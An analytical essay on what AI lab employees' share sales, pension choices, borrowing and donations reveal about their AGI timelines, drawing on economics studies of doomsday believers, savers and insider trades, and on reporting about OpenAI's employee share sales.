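| Keep $4.5m | $21m | $8.4m | $13.3m |
| Sell everything | $12m | $12m | $12m |

By this measure, selling everything is better for Tom than selling nothing. His present holding would be the best choice only if he put the chance of tripling at about 76%, an expected gain of 133%. The result depends on the assumed utility function, and a bolder person would keep more. But with almost any plausible degree of caution, someone with five-sixths of his wealth in one volatile stock would sell some of it. Employees of the chipmaker Cerebras who kept their shares after its 2026 listing saw them fall sharply within six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

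The share price already reflects what buyers expect from AGI. If buyers and Tom both think AGI by 2030 is likely, his timeline gives him no reason to expect an unusual profit. To expect one, he must believe that AGI will come sooner than buyers think, or that his lab will collect more of the gains than they think. A sceptic might also keep his shares because he expects enthusiasm about AGI to push the price up before it collapses.

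Suppose Tom also comes to think that there is a 20% chance of human extinction, regardless of how the stock would have performed. His best holding is still $4.5 million. Cash and shares are both worthless to him if everyone is dead, so that possibility doesn't affect his choice between them. Andrews and Farboodi prove a version of this for market prices: the relative price of two assets that pay out at the same date depends only on futures in which money still has some value, which for them excludes both extinction and a world of unlimited plenty. An employee who moves money from lab shares into an index fund therefore reveals very little about how likely she thinks either of these is, though she would reveal more by spending the proceeds.

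The result changes if the danger comes mainly from the lab's success. Suppose half of the futures in which Tom's stock would have tripled end in catastrophe. Among the futures he survives, the chance that the stock triples is now one in three, so he should sell $9 million of it and keep only $1 million. Chen similarly finds that a higher risk of extinction narrows the price gap between AI shares and other shares.

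Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, publicly urged his former colleagues to sell. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he thought it "somewhat implausible" that the company's value would double after a listing, but plausible that it would halve. If those are the only outcomes and the chance of doubling is one in three, the expected gain is zero and a cautious investor should sell everything. Ho doubts one of the main arguments for short timelines. He doesn't expect AI to start improving itself rapidly, because models are poor at proposing experiments and at recognising which results matter. But he also expects demand for running AI models to rise dramatically, and his main worry, which someone who expected AGI in 2028 could share, was that cheap competitors would force the labs to keep spending more than they earn.

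Ho had about $700,000 of OpenAI stock, by his own account a huge part of his wealth, and could not legally sell any of it until the company had listed and the lock-up had ended. A list of shareholders would not distinguish him from colleagues who kept their stock because they expected AGI to make them rich.

### How far one act should move an observer

The likelihood ratio measures how much an act shows about a belief. It is the probability of the act if the person holds the belief, divided by its probability if she doesn't. An observer starts with some odds that the person holds the belief and multiplies them by the ratio:

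odds after seeing the act = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio near 1 barely changes the observer's estimate. The two examples below use invented probabilities, and nobody has measured the real ones for lab staff.

In the first example, 60% of employees with short timelines sell some stock when they get the chance, compared with 50% of other employees, because some of those with short timelines want to enjoy the money before AGI. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an employee has short timelines, or odds of 1 to 1. If she sells, the odds are multiplied by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which raises the probability to about 55%. If she declines to sell, it falls to about 44%. But if employees with short timelines sell less often than others, because they expect the stock to rise more, a sale lowers the probability instead. An observer who doesn't know which group sells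 more often can't tell whether a sale should raise or lower his estimate.

The second example is an employer's pension match, in which a company adds money to what an employee pays into her 401(k). Suppose 15% of people with short timelines refuse the match, against 2% of everyone else. The ratio is 7.5, so a refusal raises the observer's estimate that she has short timelines from 50% to 88%. The ratio for accepting is 0.85 / 0.98, or about 0.87. An acceptance lowers his estimate only to about 46%, because most people in both groups accept.

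They have a good reason to accept. Say Lena's lab matches her contributions dollar for dollar and she pays 35% tax on extra income. If she takes $1,000 as salary, she can spend $650. If she puts it in the plan, the account receives $2,000. If she leaves the job two years later, the match has vested, and she withdraws everything, she still has $1,100 after the 35% tax and a 10% penalty. The match is therefore worth taking even if she wants to spend all the money before 2029. Only someone who expects money to be nearly useless very soon, or who badly needs the cash today, has a financial reason to turn it down.

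The 88% depends heavily on the assumption that hardly anyone refuses the match for other reasons. People also turn it down because they have high-interest debts or expect to leave before it vests, and some never fill in the form. If 10% of employees without short timelines refused, the ratio would be 1.5 and the observer should move only to 60%. If he had instead started with a 10% estimate that she had short timelines, the original ratio of 7.5 would bring him to 45%.

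This test is harder to apply to lab employees because many of them are rich. An employer retirement match worth $10,000 a year is a lot to someone with no other savings, but a rich employee might ignore it because he can't be bothered. Refusing the match is stronger evidence of a belief in short timelines when it comes from a junior employee who will be short of money in old age if she is wrong.

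Data on many employees doesn't make a weak test reliable. Suppose an observer learns that 56% of a lab's staff sold shares and wants to estimate how many have short timelines. With the selling rates above, the estimate is 60% of staff. But if people with and without short timelines both sell three percentage points more often than he assumed, perhaps because of a tax bill, the estimate drops to 30%. Estimates based on pension refusals are less sensitive to wrong assumptions. If 8% of staff refused the match, his estimate would be 46%, and it would fall only to 42% if the refusal rate among people without short timelines were 3% instead of 2%.

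Sale caps also make it harder to infer employees' beliefs from their sales. Imagine three people with Tom's finances who put the chance of the stock tripling at 40%, 50% and 65%. By the same calculation, they would want to sell $7.6 million, $5.5 million and $2.35 million. Under a $2 million cap, they would all sell $2 million. Tech Brew, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that around 75 current and former OpenAI employees sold the maximum of $30 million each in October 2025. An observer can infer that each wanted to sell at least that much, but not whether they were nervous about the stock or just prudent.

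### Selling as disbelief, holding as greed

The dollar value of a founder's share sales doesn't show what fraction of their holdings they sold, which is needed to compare them with someone like Tom. Critics of the labs still sometimes treat a sale as proof that insiders don't believe their own forecasts, and a refusal to sell as proof of greed. When Anthropic's shares fell after its November 2026 listing, Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, called it telling that the founders were already selling. He reported that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold around $280 million of shares, and that the seven co-founders together had filed to sell $1.96 billion. A few lines later he wrote that it was "impossible to determine their motivation", which the figures support much better.

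A critic who treats selling shares as evidence that AI lab employees don't expect AGI soon has to give some credit for sincerity to the employees who kept theirs. Under probability theory, his opinion before he sees what an employee does must equal the average of the opinions he would have after each possible act, weighted by how likely he thinks each act is. So if a sale would make him more doubtful that the employee expects AGI soon, not selling must make him less doubtful.

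A critic who calls employees greedy for holding shares they sincerely expect AGI to make worth billions accepts that they believe their own forecast. A more careful critic might say that holders are betting on hype, and expect other investors to push up the price whether or not AGI arrives. That charge is coherent, and it makes holding weaker evidence of belief. It also makes selling weaker evidence of disbelief, since an insider who thinks the hype has peaked can sell and still expect AGI in 2029.

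Defenders of lab staff can make the same mistake in reverse, explaining a sale as a wish to enjoy life before AGI and holding as confidence that AGI is coming. Either explanation may be true of a particular person. But if employees with short timelines are no more likely than others to hold their shares, holding is not evidence of short timelines, and defenders can't cite it as proof that staff mean what they say.

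### Acts that would discriminate best

An act is good evidence of what someone believes about AGI if it would be costly if they were wrong, few people have any other reason to do it, and they were free to do otherwise. Most share sales don't meet these conditions, since concentrated wealth and tax bills give nearly everyone a reason to sell and lock-ups leave many with no choice.

Long-term borrowing is better evidence of short timelines. Someone who expects extinction or universal plenty by 2030 should like a fixed-rate loan that falls due in 2050, because by then, in her view, she will have little use for money or nobody will be around to collect it. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who disagree with the market could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. An ordinary mortgage doesn't count, since most people who buy a house take one. But an employee who took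 out a large loan she didn't need, and gave the money away or spent it at once, would have very few reasons to do so other than a belief in short timelines. She would be in serious trouble in 2040 if she was wrong.

Their other suggestion was to bet that real interest rates will rise. In the simplest version of their model, the real rate is r = ρ + σg, where ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and g is growth. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year takes the real rate from 3% to 31%. Few lab employees would make such a bet in ordinary financial planning, so one who did would reveal a good deal about their beliefs. Profits from the bet would be harder to interpret, because real rates can rise for other reasons. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin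 on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded that March, Halperin put it at 2.75%. He thought efforts to fight inflation probably explained the rise in rates since the pandemic, and that markets still reflected nothing like the beliefs of people in San Francisco.

An employee who doesn't bet on rising interest rates reveals almost nothing about their timelines, because someone who expects AGI soon might expect rates to fall. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and mostly around releases after which forecasters predicted AGI would arrive sooner. In a simple model like that of Chow and colleagues, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance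 of either extinction or unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that AI may be enriching people who save much of what they earn, or making US government debt look safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, even though the data come from one of the most heavily traded markets in the world.

Bets with a deadline are more direct evidence of someone's timeline than shares are. The buyer of a contract that pays only if AI passes a specified test by 2029 loses the whole stake if AI passes it later, whereas a share that falls can recover. The amount matters, because a researcher who stakes $100 may just be having fun. Options that pay only if an AI company's share price passes some level by a set date are less direct evidence, since the buyer also has to be right about which company will gain.

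The most informative detail about a donation is when a charity can spend the money. A pledge to give away most of one's wealth eventually is consistent with any AGI timeline, and so is a gift to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but may pay the money out years later. Tech Brew reported that some OpenAI employees who reached the sale cap put remaining shares into such funds, which can make sense for tax reasons alone. Someone who says AGI will probably arrive by 2029, and that her money can help only before then, should be trying to get most of it to working charities by 2028. If she plans to spread her gifts evenly over thirty years, she probably doubts one of those two statements, or doubts that charities could use the money well any faster.

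## How well financial choices reveal beliefs in other settings

In May 2011, four economists offered followers of Harold Camping a choice much like a bet with a deadline. Camping, an elderly Christian radio host in California, had calculated from the Bible that Judgment Day would fall on May 21. The saved would rise to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until God destroyed it on October 21. Either way, money would be useless from May 22. Camping's followers agreed on both the event and the day, whereas AI lab staff who say that money won't matter after AGI can mean several different things and have different dates in mind.

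### Five dollars now or $500 after the end of the world

For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) set up a table outside Camping's Bible study thirteen days before the date, and again six days before it. Each volunteer received a sheet showing 50 balls with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Coin tosses decided whether her answers counted. If they did, the economists drew a ball from a bag. She received a post-dated cheque for the amount on it if she had circled that amount, and a $5 cheque at once if she hadn't. She had no reason to bluff, since her answers determined only which offers she accepted, not their amounts.

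The smallest amount she circled, V, reveals how likely she thought it was that the world would go on:

5 = δ × p × V

Here p is the chance that she will still have a use for money in four weeks, and δ is what a dollar in four weeks is worth to her today if she is sure she will have a use for it. A perfectly patient person, whose δ is 1, would ask for $10 if she thought the prophecy had a 50% chance of coming true and $25 if she thought it had an 80% chance.

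To estimate δ, the economists made the same offer to 29 members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Judgment Day, but hold that nobody can know the date. Their median answer was $7, so δ was 5/7, or about 0.71. All but one of the 23 Camping followers turned down every amount below $500, and the exception asked for $200. Putting $500, the highest amount on the sheet, into the equation gives a p of 0.014, so the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

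The result is strong evidence that the followers were sincere. Volunteers chose privately and anonymously, so they had little to gain by showing off their faith. If the followers had only been repeating what their group expected, they should have chosen much as the Adventists did. The Adventists' answers also make it unlikely that the followers misunderstood the sheet or doubted that the economists would pay.

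The experiment was small, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some refused because the draw seemed like gambling or because they would not work on the Sabbath, so the study probably missed some of the strictest believers. The stakes were also low because ethics rules kept the economists from offering sums large enough to put pressure on people, and they wondered whether a believer would have turned down $500,000. They varied the chance that the choice would count from 6% to 50% and saw no difference in the answers, but a difference could easily go undetected in a group of 23. Employees with millions in stock have far more reason to reconsider a belief before acting on it.

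The Adventists are arguably a better model for most lab staff than Camping's followers are. On average they put the chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes at about 40%, yet they made ordinary choices between money now and money in four weeks. A large but undated risk hardly affects such a choice, and its effect can be hard to see even over several years. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that money will be useless to her by the end of 2031. If a colleague who sees no such risk would accept $1,000 then in place of $1,000 now, the engineer would need about $1,430. An observer could easily put that extra return of 7.4% a year down to impatience, since the median Adventist wanted 40% more for waiting four weeks.

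The Rapture that Camping had predicted for May 21 did not come. About two hours after the predicted start, the moderator of an online forum for believers posted an essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When that failed too, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Members kept proposing new dates until Camping announced on May 23 that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. AI forecasters can have good reasons to change their dates, since they learn from each new model. But because dates move, anyone comparing an employee's finances with her timeline needs evidence of what she believed when she made the decision, which is more reliable than her recollection years later.

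### Saving less for a future that may not come

People who feared nuclear war, like most people who fear AI, could not say exactly when disaster would come. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, investigated whether Americans saved less when the danger seemed greater. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, reasons that a greater threat shortens the future that people plan for, which makes them less willing to put off spending. He added a measure of the threat to a standard equation for national saving. One such measure was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe. The estimated effect was large, but he did not regard his first tests as conclusive. Saving also changes with inflation, taxes and recessions, and a few decades of one country's history contain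 too few independent swings in the threat to separate these causes.

Comparing countries avoids part of this problem. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) used Gallup polls from 19 mostly rich countries between 1981 and 1984. After allowing for other influences on saving, a 10% increase in the fraction of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

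That estimate looks too large to be the direct effect of fear on the people who expressed it. Suppose 10% of people come to expect a war and nobody else changes how much they save. To lower the national saving rate by 4.1 points, each of them would have to cut their saving by 41% of an average income, and few people save that much. Either the fear also affected many people who told Gallup that war was unlikely, or countries where more people feared war differed from the others in some other way that reduced saving. With only 19 countries, one or two unusual ones could also have strongly influenced the result.

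In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod looked at individuals instead, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who expressed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. They also planned to save less relative to what they already had. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, but it rests on what people told an interviewer about their fears and finances. Someone in a gloomy mood might exaggerate the danger of war and also be pessimistic about her savings.

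Fear of an early death from any cause should have the same effect. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) tested this by surveying people about their own chances of survival. In a working-paper version, nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28 to 78 estimated how likely they were to live another one, two, five or ten years. Judged against official life tables, younger people were too pessimistic about the next few years, apparently because they gave too much weight to vivid ways to die, such as plane crashes and violence. People past retirement were too optimistic about reaching extreme old age.

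Pessimists saved less. Heimer and colleagues estimated how behaviour would differ between someone two standard deviations below the average in optimism about survival and someone two standard deviations above it, which is nearly the whole range of opinion:

| Behaviour | Very pessimistic | Very optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more than she earns | 13% | 5% |
| Spends all her monthly income | 40% | 24% |
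| Saves around 10% of income | 33% | 50% |
| Saves around 25% of income | 11% | 17% |
| Expects to leave savings untouched for at least ten years | 22% | 44% |

The link between optimism and saving was at least as strong as the link between financial literacy and saving, and most of it remained after the researchers controlled for income and education. But one person's saving is weak evidence of what she believes. If very pessimistic and very optimistic people are equally common, someone who spends her whole income is 40/24, or about 1.7, times as likely to be very pessimistic as very optimistic. An observer deciding between the two should therefore raise the probability that she is very pessimistic from 50% to about 63%. Most people are much closer to the average than either group, so comparing their saving would usually give even weaker evidence.

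The survey can't prove that the beliefs caused the saving, because the researchers could not ethically make people expect to die young. They showed half the respondents accurate survival rates, but this barely changed what people said about their own chances. To estimate the effect on lifetime wealth, they put the survey beliefs into a standard model of saving. In the model, the beliefs made young people save about 10% too little in the working paper and 26% too little in the published article. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

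It is also unclear how literally to take the probabilities people state. In their first survey, of only 400 people, Heimer and colleagues found that the average 28-year-old put his chance of living one more year at 94.6%, when the true figure was 99.9%. At that yearly risk, he would have a 76% chance of surviving five years, but men of that age put their five-year chance at 92.8%. Most respondents answered for only one period, so few individuals contradicted themselves, but as a group they gave nearly the same risk of death for one year as for five. Lab employees are more used to discussing probabilities, but a researcher who tells a reporter that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade may never have used that number to make a plan. Her pension contributions might not match it even if she is sincere.

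### What investors expect and what they own

*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) matched people's forecasts to records of their actual investments, whereas savings surveys usually rely on what people report about their own finances. Vanguard, one of the world's largest investment firms, surveyed a nearly random sample of its US clients every two months and collected 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020. Respondents had an average of $520,000 with the firm. They stated what return they expected from the US stock market over the next year, and the researchers could see what fraction of each person's account was in stocks.

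A textbook model by the economist Robert Merton predicts that this fraction should be

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk and σ is the standard deviation of stock returns. Historically, σ has been about 20% a year, so σ² is 0.04. For a moderately cautious investor with a γ of 4, each extra percentage point of expected return should add 1 / (4 × 0.04) = 6.25 points to the share in stocks. In the Vanguard data it added about 0.7. If one client expected a return of 5% and another 10%, the model would put their shares in stocks 31 points apart, but the actual difference would be three or four points. Caution alone can't explain this, because γ would have to be 36, and experiments usually find values between 3 and 10.

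Some of the gap comes from errors in the stated forecasts. Vanguard asked for expected returns in two ways, which let the researchers correct for part of this error. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from taxes, inattention, infrequent trading and people's doubts about their own opinions.

| Group | Extra points in stocks for each extra point of expected return |
|---|---|
| Merton's model, with γ = 4 | 6.25 |
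| All respondents, uncorrected | 0.69 |
| All respondents, corrected for noise | 1.18 |
| Monthly turnover below 0.5% of the portfolio | 0.74 |
| Monthly turnover above 4% | 1.76 |
| Little or no confidence in their forecast | 0.81 |
| Extreme confidence in their forecast | 1.45 |
| Frequent traders who log in often, are extremely confident and use tax-advantaged accounts | 3.55 |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1 to 6. It suggests that the model works reasonably well for people who resemble the investors it describes, but hardly any real investors do.

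Giglio and colleagues found that the same clients' holdings matched their beliefs more closely in tax-advantaged retirement accounts than in ordinary accounts, where selling can trigger a tax bill. The match was somewhat weaker in workplace retirement plans than in retirement accounts that people managed themselves, though the difference could be due to chance. Many employers enrol staff automatically and choose a default investment for them. Among Vanguard savers who joined this way, 89% still had everything in the default after a year. A lab engineer's 401(k) may therefore hold only her plan's default investment, even if she has strong views on when AGI will arrive.

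The study also tracked the same people over time. When stocks crashed in March 2020, the average expected return fell by more than four percentage points. Under Merton's model, investors would have cut their share in stocks by about 25 points, but they made only small changes. A change in a client's expectations did not make her noticeably more likely to trade. But when she traded for some other reason, her expectations influenced whether she bought or sold and how much. In periods when a client traded, each extra point of expected return was associated with about 0.6 points more in stocks, compared with 0.2 over all periods. The figure rose to 0.9 when she had just added a large amount of new money to the account.

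This last result is useful for studying lab staff, who receive large sums at irregular intervals. An employee who has left her stock alone since it vested may not have thought about it for a year. When she receives $2 million from a tender offer, she has to decide what to do with it, so that choice is probably better evidence of her beliefs than the stock she had left alone.

Vanguard's clients differ from lab staff in other ways. Respondents were 60 years old on average, and only 2.5% to 4% of clients answered when first contacted. They forecast the whole stock market over one year, a subject on which few had inside knowledge or strong feelings. Lab employees have thought about AI a great deal and have far more at stake in one company, so their holdings might match their beliefs more closely. But the Vanguard clients could sell on any day, whereas sale caps and lock-ups prevent many lab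 employees from acting on their opinions.

### Why purchases by insiders reveal more than sales

Company directors and executives, like lab staff, own stock in their employer and know things that outsiders don't. If they trade on that knowledge, the stock should tend to do well after they buy and badly after they sell. Lakonishok and Lee, in *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, tested this for every company on the three main US exchanges from 1975 to 1995. Purchases predicted higher returns, mostly at smaller companies, but sales did not appear to predict returns.

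The difference makes sense because people buy and sell for different reasons. An executive who buys her own company's stock adds to a risk she already bears through her salary and existing shares, so she presumably expects the price to rise. She might sell to buy a house, pay tax or spread her risk, whatever she expects the price to do. The trades available to journalists who write about lab staff are nearly always sales, since employees receive their stock as pay and seldom buy any. If shares were available and company rules allowed it, an engineer who used her savings to buy more of her own lab's stock would provide much better evidence of confidence than a colleague who merely kept what she had. Even then, the research gives less reason to expect such purchases to be informative at a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

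Some trades are so regular that they reveal nothing new about what the trader believes. An executive who sells every February, for example, would probably have sold this February whatever they expected the stock to do. In *Decoding Inside Information*, Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2010) separated predictable insiders from the rest in advance, then tracked how the stocks performed. Routine trades made up more than half of the total. An investor who copied them would have earned essentially nothing beyond the normal return, while one who copied the other, "opportunistic" trades would have beaten it by 0.82 percentage points a month, or about 10% a year. The opportunistic trades also predicted later news about the company. For sales, though, much of the gap between the two groups seems to come from stocks that did well after routine selling, which makes it weaker evidence that opportunistic sellers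 foresee trouble.

For a lab employee, the equivalent of a routine trade is selling the maximum in every tender offer, or selling a few thousand shares a month under a 10b5-1 plan. If she sold the maximum in three offers and nothing in the fourth, the change would be more informative about her beliefs than any of the sales. Observers would need her personal trading history to notice it.

The fraction sold matters as well. Investment Executive, a trade newspaper, reported on a study of US insider trades from 1987 to 2002 that compared the size of each trade with what the insider owned. The more of their stock insiders sold, the better their sales predicted how the stock did over the next three months. Selling only a small part of their holdings was, if anything, a good sign for the stock.

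All this research tests whether insiders know more than other investors about their company's prospects. An employee can have that knowledge without having any opinion about when AGI will arrive. An engineer's sale may have something to do with her timeline if she sold because she had seen a disappointing new model, but probably not if she sold because she had seen next year's computing bill. The researchers could also check their results against share prices within months, while a belief about AGI in 2030 may take years to prove right or wrong.

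A version of the Camping experiment would come closer to measuring beliefs about AGI timing. An economist could privately offer lab staff a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, repeat the offer for several later dates, and do the same with engineers of similar age and wealth at companies that don't build AI. For example, one lab employee might think there is a 10% chance that money will be useless to her by the end of 2028 and a 70% chance by the end of 2031. Apart from that risk, she might want 10% a year for waiting.

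| Payment date | Amount she would need | Amount an equally patient engineer without these beliefs would need |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | $1,344 | $1,210 |
| End of 2031 | $5,368 | $1,611 |

Ordinary impatience could easily explain the first row but not the jump between the rows, which would also show roughly when she expects the change. The test would still miss a colleague who is just as sure of AGI by 2031 but expects to need money more afterwards, unless the economist also asked him what he thinks money will be worth then.

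## Share sales by OpenAI staff

OpenAI's share sales have let hundreds of people choose between a fixed price now and an unknown amount later, for larger sums than economists could afford to offer in an experiment. But OpenAI runs the sales to keep its staff rather than to measure their beliefs. The company decides who may sell, how much and when, and outsiders learn little more than the totals.

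The table lists the sales that reporters have described. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Date | Valuation | Buyer | Who could sell | Cap per person | Amount sold | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | – | – | Current and former staff | – | – | – |
| April to June 2023 | about $27bn | Outside investors | Current and former staff | – | – | – |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | $86bn | Investors led by Thrive Capital | Current and former staff | – | – | – |
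| December 2024 | $157bn ($210 a share) | SoftBank | About 400 people with stock issued over two years earlier | $10m | about $1.5bn | – |
| Spring 2025 | – | SoftBank | A small group of current and former staff | – | about $240m | – |
| Summer 2025 | $300bn | SoftBank | – | – | $1bn | – |
| October 2025 | $500bn | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years | $30m | $6.6bn | more than 600 |
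| August 2026 | $852bn | OpenAI itself | Current and former staff | – | about $7bn | – |

Little is known about the first three share sales. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees up to $2 million, according to Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), a repost of CNBC's reporting. In 2023, when OpenAI had about 400 employees, The Information reported that staff were selling "profit units", rights to a share of the company's future profits. The next sale came later than planned and valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

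*Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 400 people could sell a combined $2 billion of stock in the December 2024 sale, an average of $5 million each, and that SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion of it. Later reports put the amount sold at $1.5 billion. That is 75% of the eligible stock but 94% of SoftBank's limit, so some holders may have wanted to sell more than they could.

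### How much staff have taken out

The Information put all sales by current and former staff from 2021 to spring 2025 at nearly $3 billion. Subtracting the two SoftBank purchases in that period leaves roughly $1.2 billion for the first three sales. SoftBank's $1 billion purchase in summer 2025, the October sale and the August 2026 buyback bring the total to about $17.6 billion before tax.

A second estimate gives a similar result. Wilson cites a June 2026 report that employees had received more than $9 billion from OpenAI's share sales by then. The August buyback brings that total to more than $16 billion. The report counted at least eight sales, but the table lists only seven before August. One sale may never have become public, or the report may have counted a separate round for former staff. Either way, more than three-quarters of the money came from two sales less than a year apart. 李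 reaches a total of over $15 billion from just the three largest sales in *IPO前再套现*, though the article wrongly dates the October 2025 sale to 2024.

These sums are huge for employees, but the October sellers sold only about 1.3% of OpenAI, and the August sellers about 0.8%.

### What the October 2025 totals hide

The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Ghaffary (2025) reported the figure in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX* on the day the news broke, citing an unnamed person familiar with the deal. A source gave Reuters the same figure that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI hits US$500 billion valuation after share sale to SoftBank, others* (2025).

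The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that more than 600 people sold shares and roughly 75 of them sold the full $30 million (the figures are in the opening of its article, which The Currency republished). Those 75 received about $2.25 billion (75 × $30 million), or roughly a third of the total. The remaining $4.35 billion went to at least 525 people, an average of about $8 million each.

Without a cap, one of the 75 might have sold $31 million and another $300 million. OpenAI had just tripled the cap from $10 million to $30 million. Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day* reports that the old limit had frustrated top researchers and engineers, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* attributes the change to a request from investors. Both may be true. Meta was also trying to hire OpenAI's researchers with nine-figure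 offers at the time. Under the old cap, the same 75 people would have sold at most $750 million, so the total would have been at least $1.5 billion lower even if nobody's beliefs about AGI had been different.

The most useful missing figure is the fraction of their holding that each person sold. Stock that employees received in 2019 had grown more than a hundredfold in value by the time of the sale. Selling $30 million would leave an engineer with a quarter of an early grant worth $40 million, but more than nine-tenths of one worth $400 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth around $30 billion, so $30 million would be about a thousandth of it. At least some of the people who sold up to the cap had shares left over, which they put into donor-advised funds.

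In principle, the 525 or more who sold less than $30 million reveal more, since the cap didn't stop them. But some had probably run out of eligible stock. The total doesn't distinguish between an engineer who sold $8 million because that was all she had and a colleague who sold $8 million out of $25 million.

OpenAI first planned a $6 billion share sale, then raised the limit to $10.3 billion, according to Newsio's *OpenAI boosts size of secondary share sale to $10.3 billion* (2025). Staff sold $6.6 billion, about 64% of the limit. Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) quotes an unnamed person briefed on internal discussions, who said the company saw staff selling less than the limit as a vote of confidence in its long-term prospects.

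That reading depends on what the $10.3 billion measured. If it was the sum of everyone's individual limits, the people below the cap sold $4.35 billion of a possible $8.05 billion, or 54%, which would mean they could have sold more but often chose to hold. If it was only a ceiling for the whole deal, the 64% could reflect little more than a high ceiling set by OpenAI. Holders could also have had reasons to wait that don't require a view on AGI, such as putting off a tax bill or hoping for a better price at an IPO, as some Anthropic staff may have done in their own sale in early 2026.

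### The August 2026 buyback

OpenAI bought the shares itself in August 2026, with its own money (赵, *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*). According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), the company had been preparing the deal since it raised $122 billion in March, and it priced the shares at the valuation from that round.

Staff therefore had to decide in August whether to accept a price that investors had set in March. OpenAI had confidentially filed for an IPO in June, but CTech described the company's plans as uncertain. Staff who kept their shares might have to wait for a listing and then for the end of a lock-up. Anthropic's valuation had also passed OpenAI's. An engineer who expected AGI in 2028 but thought Anthropic would build it had good reason to sell her OpenAI shares. So did a colleague who expected no AGI at all and wanted cash without a long wait.

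Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the take-up without knowing the cap, the number of sellers or the amount the company was willing to buy. The $7 billion is slightly more than the October total, but the price per share had risen a good deal since then, so staff probably sold fewer shares than in October.

### Former staff before and after June 2024

Until June 2024, how much people could sell depended on whether they still worked at OpenAI and, if not, where they had gone. Current employees sold first, while former employees had to wait, typically for months. Those who had joined a competitor couldn't take part in the tender offers and had to arrange a separate deal with OpenAI or an investor it had approved in advance. OpenAI said it excluded them because the law required it to give all participants in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced deals with Microsoft.

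Departing employees also had to sign exit papers to take part in future sales. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, reported that the papers banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for life and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI apologised in May 2024 and dropped the condition.

Another document let OpenAI buy a former employee's stake at any time for its "fair market value." This alarmed former staff because they'd had to tell the US tax authorities that each grant was worth $0 when they received it. They asked whether OpenAI could now take their stock for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0.

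All of this gave staff strong reasons to sell that had nothing to do with AGI. In 2023, an engineer with $10 million of vested units who was thinking of resigning could sell them all at once under the $10 million limit if she sold before she left. If she left first, she could sell only $2 million at a time, which would take five years at roughly one sale a year. Selling before resigning therefore made sense for someone who expected AGI by 2028 and wanted to enjoy the money first, but also for someone who never thought about AGI and didn't trust OpenAI to let her sell later.

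Fear of losing the equity altogether works like a lower p, the earlier formula's term for the chance that a person will still own the money later. If the engineer thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI would take her units or permanently bar her from selling them, the units had to be worth 25% more on average in the other cases to match cash today. The old rules also made some former staff look more confident than they were. A former researcher with $20 million of stock who sold $2 million, the most she was allowed to sell, seemed to be keeping the other 90% by choice.

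OpenAI changed its share sale rules in June 2024, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, people at competitors could join the official sales, and the company promised not to enforce the forced buyout clause. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

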